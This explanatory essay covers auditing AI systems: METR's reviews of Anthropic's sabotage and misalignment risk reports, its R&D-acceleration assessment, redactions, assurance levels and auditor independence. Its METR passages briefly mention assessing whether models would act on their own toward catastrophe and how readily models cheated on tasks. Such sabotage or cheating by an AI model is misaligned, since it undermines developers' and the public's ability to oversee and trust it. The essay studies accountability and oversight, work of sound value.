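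### Repeating the tests

To repeat the hiring company's test, an outsider would ideally run the same applications through the same version of the program. If the results match, the company probably reported them honestly. But the company can't hand over real applications, because they contain personal data, so the outsider has to invent some. If the results then differ, the outsider can't easily tell whether the company misreported its test, the program has been updated since, or the invented applicants differ from the real ones. A company can make its work easier to check by publishing the version number and a set of artificial test cases, and by keeping the old version available for a few months.

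Repeating an internal test exactly also repeats any mistake in its design. Outsiders often learn more by changing the inputs, as Prabhu and colleagues did when they ran Twitter's cropping code on a kind of picture the company's auditors had not tried.

Researchers who probe a commercial system without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend legal protections, called safe harbours, for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protections would depend on researchers following established good practice, and people harmed by an AI system should still be able to hold someone liable.

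Even with legal protection, outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the company gives them access. This seriously limits checks on frontier developers, which may use their most capable models internally for months before releasing them.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR in several times, on different terms.

| Published | Subject | What METR had to go on |
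|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts of the report, including the unpublished passages, and Anthropic's answers to questions |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Five unpublished passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment section of the August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report |
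| 5 November 2026 | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data, about fifteen interviews and the private version of the August report |

The first of these reviews began as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They assessed the risk that a model already in use would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible.

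METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) mainly tested the report's argument. METR read the report both with and without the redacted passages, so it could tell readers that the redactions were on balance justified, which they could not have checked themselves. Anthropic also revised its drafts during the review.

METR relied largely on what Anthropic told it about the assumptions behind the report, and acknowledged that it had to take many of the answers on trust. It also said its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. The review was therefore good evidence that the argument was coherent, but much weaker evidence that its factual claims were true.

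Before the March review, METR had measured the time horizons of several Claude models (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can usually complete. METR had not collected these results for the review, but they informed its view of how capable the models were and how readily they cheated. Even a little independent evidence like this makes it harder for a company to mislead a reviewer, because the company's answers have to agree with measurements it doesn't control.

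For the lighter review of 20 October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of their review or to veto it, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and improved a method but did not change their conclusions.

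That is reassuring about this review, but the veto is still a problem because a review that Anthropic had blocked would have left no public trace. Readers of a favourable review published under such terms should ask how many others the company commissioned. Jurkovic and colleagues expected later work to have different terms.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's next project went much further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of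 what it could see, which includes the computing power used in each kind of training, test scores for internal models and the company's own forecasts.

METR staff assessed how much AI was speeding up AI development. Most of those involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

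The main public evidence is Anthropic's version, for its own models, of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic may have underestimated its earlier models, or that it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

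An outsider could not have made this estimate from released models alone. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at those models could argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. Adding recent internal models helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

METR also compared Anthropic's public report from August with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor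 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The sentence in the public report was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it gave readers the wrong impression, because it stated confidently that the company was below the threshold when the estimate was uncertain and very close to it. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone. METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration.

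The understatement mattered because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for this kind of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organisations therefore disagreed about how close the company was to needing stronger precautions.

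### What the redactions leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states near the top that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind those conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue.

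One important improvement over the terms of the 20 October review was that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions therefore matter more than if they had hidden a single clear measurement, which readers could have accepted on METR's word with little loss. Other experts need to see the evidence to know whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

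Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had already explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Its answer was to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's and let them publish their evidence and conclusions.

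Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

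Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic's reason for not publishing is serious and not only commercial. If the material would speed up other developers, publishing it would add to the acceleration that worries METR. But a confidential copy for a committee would speed up a competitor only if someone leaked it, and Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting members read the report in a secure room.

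For now, readers of the November assessment have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which readers of the August report had to trust. This is an improvement because METR had no fee to lose, listed what it could not discuss, and published a criticism of the company's own report. But METR needs Anthropic's permission to come back, which gives it some reason to be tactful if it expects to need access again next year.

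### Levels of assurance

A full third-party audit would rely less on the company's goodwill. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose giving outside auditors deep access to private information so they can check frontier developers' safety and security claims and measure the developers' practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

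Their main idea is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mostly about one system. The second level requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter.

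Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best that existed in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the most advanced developers to reach the second level soon. The top two levels aren't yet possible, technically or organisationally, so an outside audit can't currently prove that a company is honest, even if the company claims it has.

A scale helps distinguish between METR reviews that a press release might otherwise describe identically as "independent review by METR". The 2025 sabotage review fits the first level. The November assessment had the deeper access expected at the second level, but it examined only one question, so it can't provide the wider assurance about the company that the second level also requires.

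The proposal also includes rules on independence:

- **Fees:** auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company.
- **Terms:** standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor.
- **Cooling-off:** people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. An auditor who hopes to be hired next year might otherwise go easy on a future employer.
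- **Criteria:** auditors could define their own measures and standards instead of confirming the ones the company had picked. The auditors in the White House accord lack this freedom, since they check whether controls work as the company intended.

The company would have a set process for correcting factual errors but could not influence the conclusions. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would expire when they changed. For the hiring program, a finding about version 2.3 would expire when the company retrained the model. The board, executives and sometimes a regulator would receive the full report, while the public might see only a summary or a redacted version.

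The auditors would also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Nobody has yet tried the proposal as a whole. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and would gain influence if such audits became normal. Their case for more auditing therefore deserves close scrutiny, but self-interest hardly explains the proposed rules on fees and cooling-off periods, which would make their own work harder.

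### Who pays the auditor

Payment is the hardest of these problems to solve by disclosure alone. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. They would test models and safeguards, follow decisions as the company made them and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

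Anthropic pays its evaluator, Accenture, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else could choose the auditor, so an auditor who reported problems would not risk losing the next contract.

A month later, Anthropic listed independence as one requirement for evaluators, meaning that they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough that one client may not matter much to it, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and an alarming report about a leading model could hurt that business. METR, which took no fee, meets Anthropic's definition more easily.

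### What HireVue's audit covered

An earlier case shows that a hired auditor can do honest work and still support a claim the work doesn't justify. In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for video job interviews, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, the consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue's press release quoted the conclusion that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

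Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and argued in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that it did not support such a broad claim. ORCAA had examined only one use of the software, and had not looked at the facial analysis or the predictions of job performance that HireVue's critics had complained about. HireVue announced at about the same time that it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments, which makes leaving it out of the audit easier to defend. But a job applicant who read the press release could reasonably have thought that ORCAA had cleared everything HireVue sold.

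A hired auditor tests only what the client has agreed to pay for, and the client writes the press release, so the client can claim more than the audit showed. If an auditor tested the hiring program only on applications for sales jobs, the company could announce that independent experts had found the program fair without mentioning that most of its customers use it to hire engineers. One remedy is a contract clause that requires the company to state the scope wherever it quotes the conclusion and allows the auditor to correct the company in public.

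Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call the general problem audit-washing. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), they warn that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a company is complying with laws and norms. The company gets credit for an audit without doing the work, and may be able to use the audit as cover for continuing a harmful practice. Both internal and external audits can be used this way. An outsider therefore has reason to check whether the public claim goes further than the evidence, even when the auditor has an excellent reputation.

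### Which auditors bring about change

Few people can do this checking, or at least few could in 2022. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini compiled a list of 438 people and 189 organisations that carried out algorithmic audits or closely related work for their paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*. The list was broad, so the number of experienced auditors was probably well below 438.

From this they drew six recommendations. The law should require companies to undergo independent audits against clear standards, and to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them. Companies should have to disclose the main parts of the findings. Auditors should consider harm that has already happened, with a standard way to report it, and should involve the people most likely to be harmed. Finally, someone should evaluate the auditors, and perhaps accredit them. Most of these recommendations reappear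 in some form in the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which suggests that people in the field have known about these gaps for some time.

Adding more auditors would not necessarily lead to more change. Birhane and colleagues compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to anyone being held to account. The design of the audit, its methods and the institutions around it mattered more than whether the auditor was inside or outside the company.

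Earlier cases fit this conclusion. An internal review led Amazon to abandon its hiring algorithm, while American courts went on using COMPAS after ProPublica's analysis made it notorious. But outsiders succeeded with Gender Shades and again with Facebook's advertising. In 2016, ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers exclude people from housing advertisements by race. Civil rights groups, which had the means to act on this evidence, investigated further and sued. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, sex or postcode.

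Insiders have more access and outsiders are freer to protest, but neither advantage helps much if the person who receives the finding lacks the power or the will to act on it. The auditor's employer is therefore only one of several things to look at when judging an internal audit.

### A checklist for readers

A reader with a company's audit report in hand can start with these questions.

1. **Which system and version did the auditors examine?** If the public now uses a different version, the findings may no longer apply.
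2. **What standard did they use, and who set it?** A limit that the company chose after seeing the results is worth very little.
3. **How many cases did they test in each group or category?** Without this number, "no significant difference" could mean that they hardly looked.
4. **What did they inspect themselves, and what did staff tell them?** Conclusions that rest on staff answers are only as good as those answers.
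5. **Who paid them, and who could remove them?** The same questions about scope, access, pay and publication apply to employees and hired firms.
6. **Could the company redact the report or block it?** If so, look for a statement of what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it.
7. **Does the press release go further than the report?** Compare the scope of the two before believing either.
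8. **What changed as a result?** Look for a named owner, a date and a repeat of the test that the system failed.
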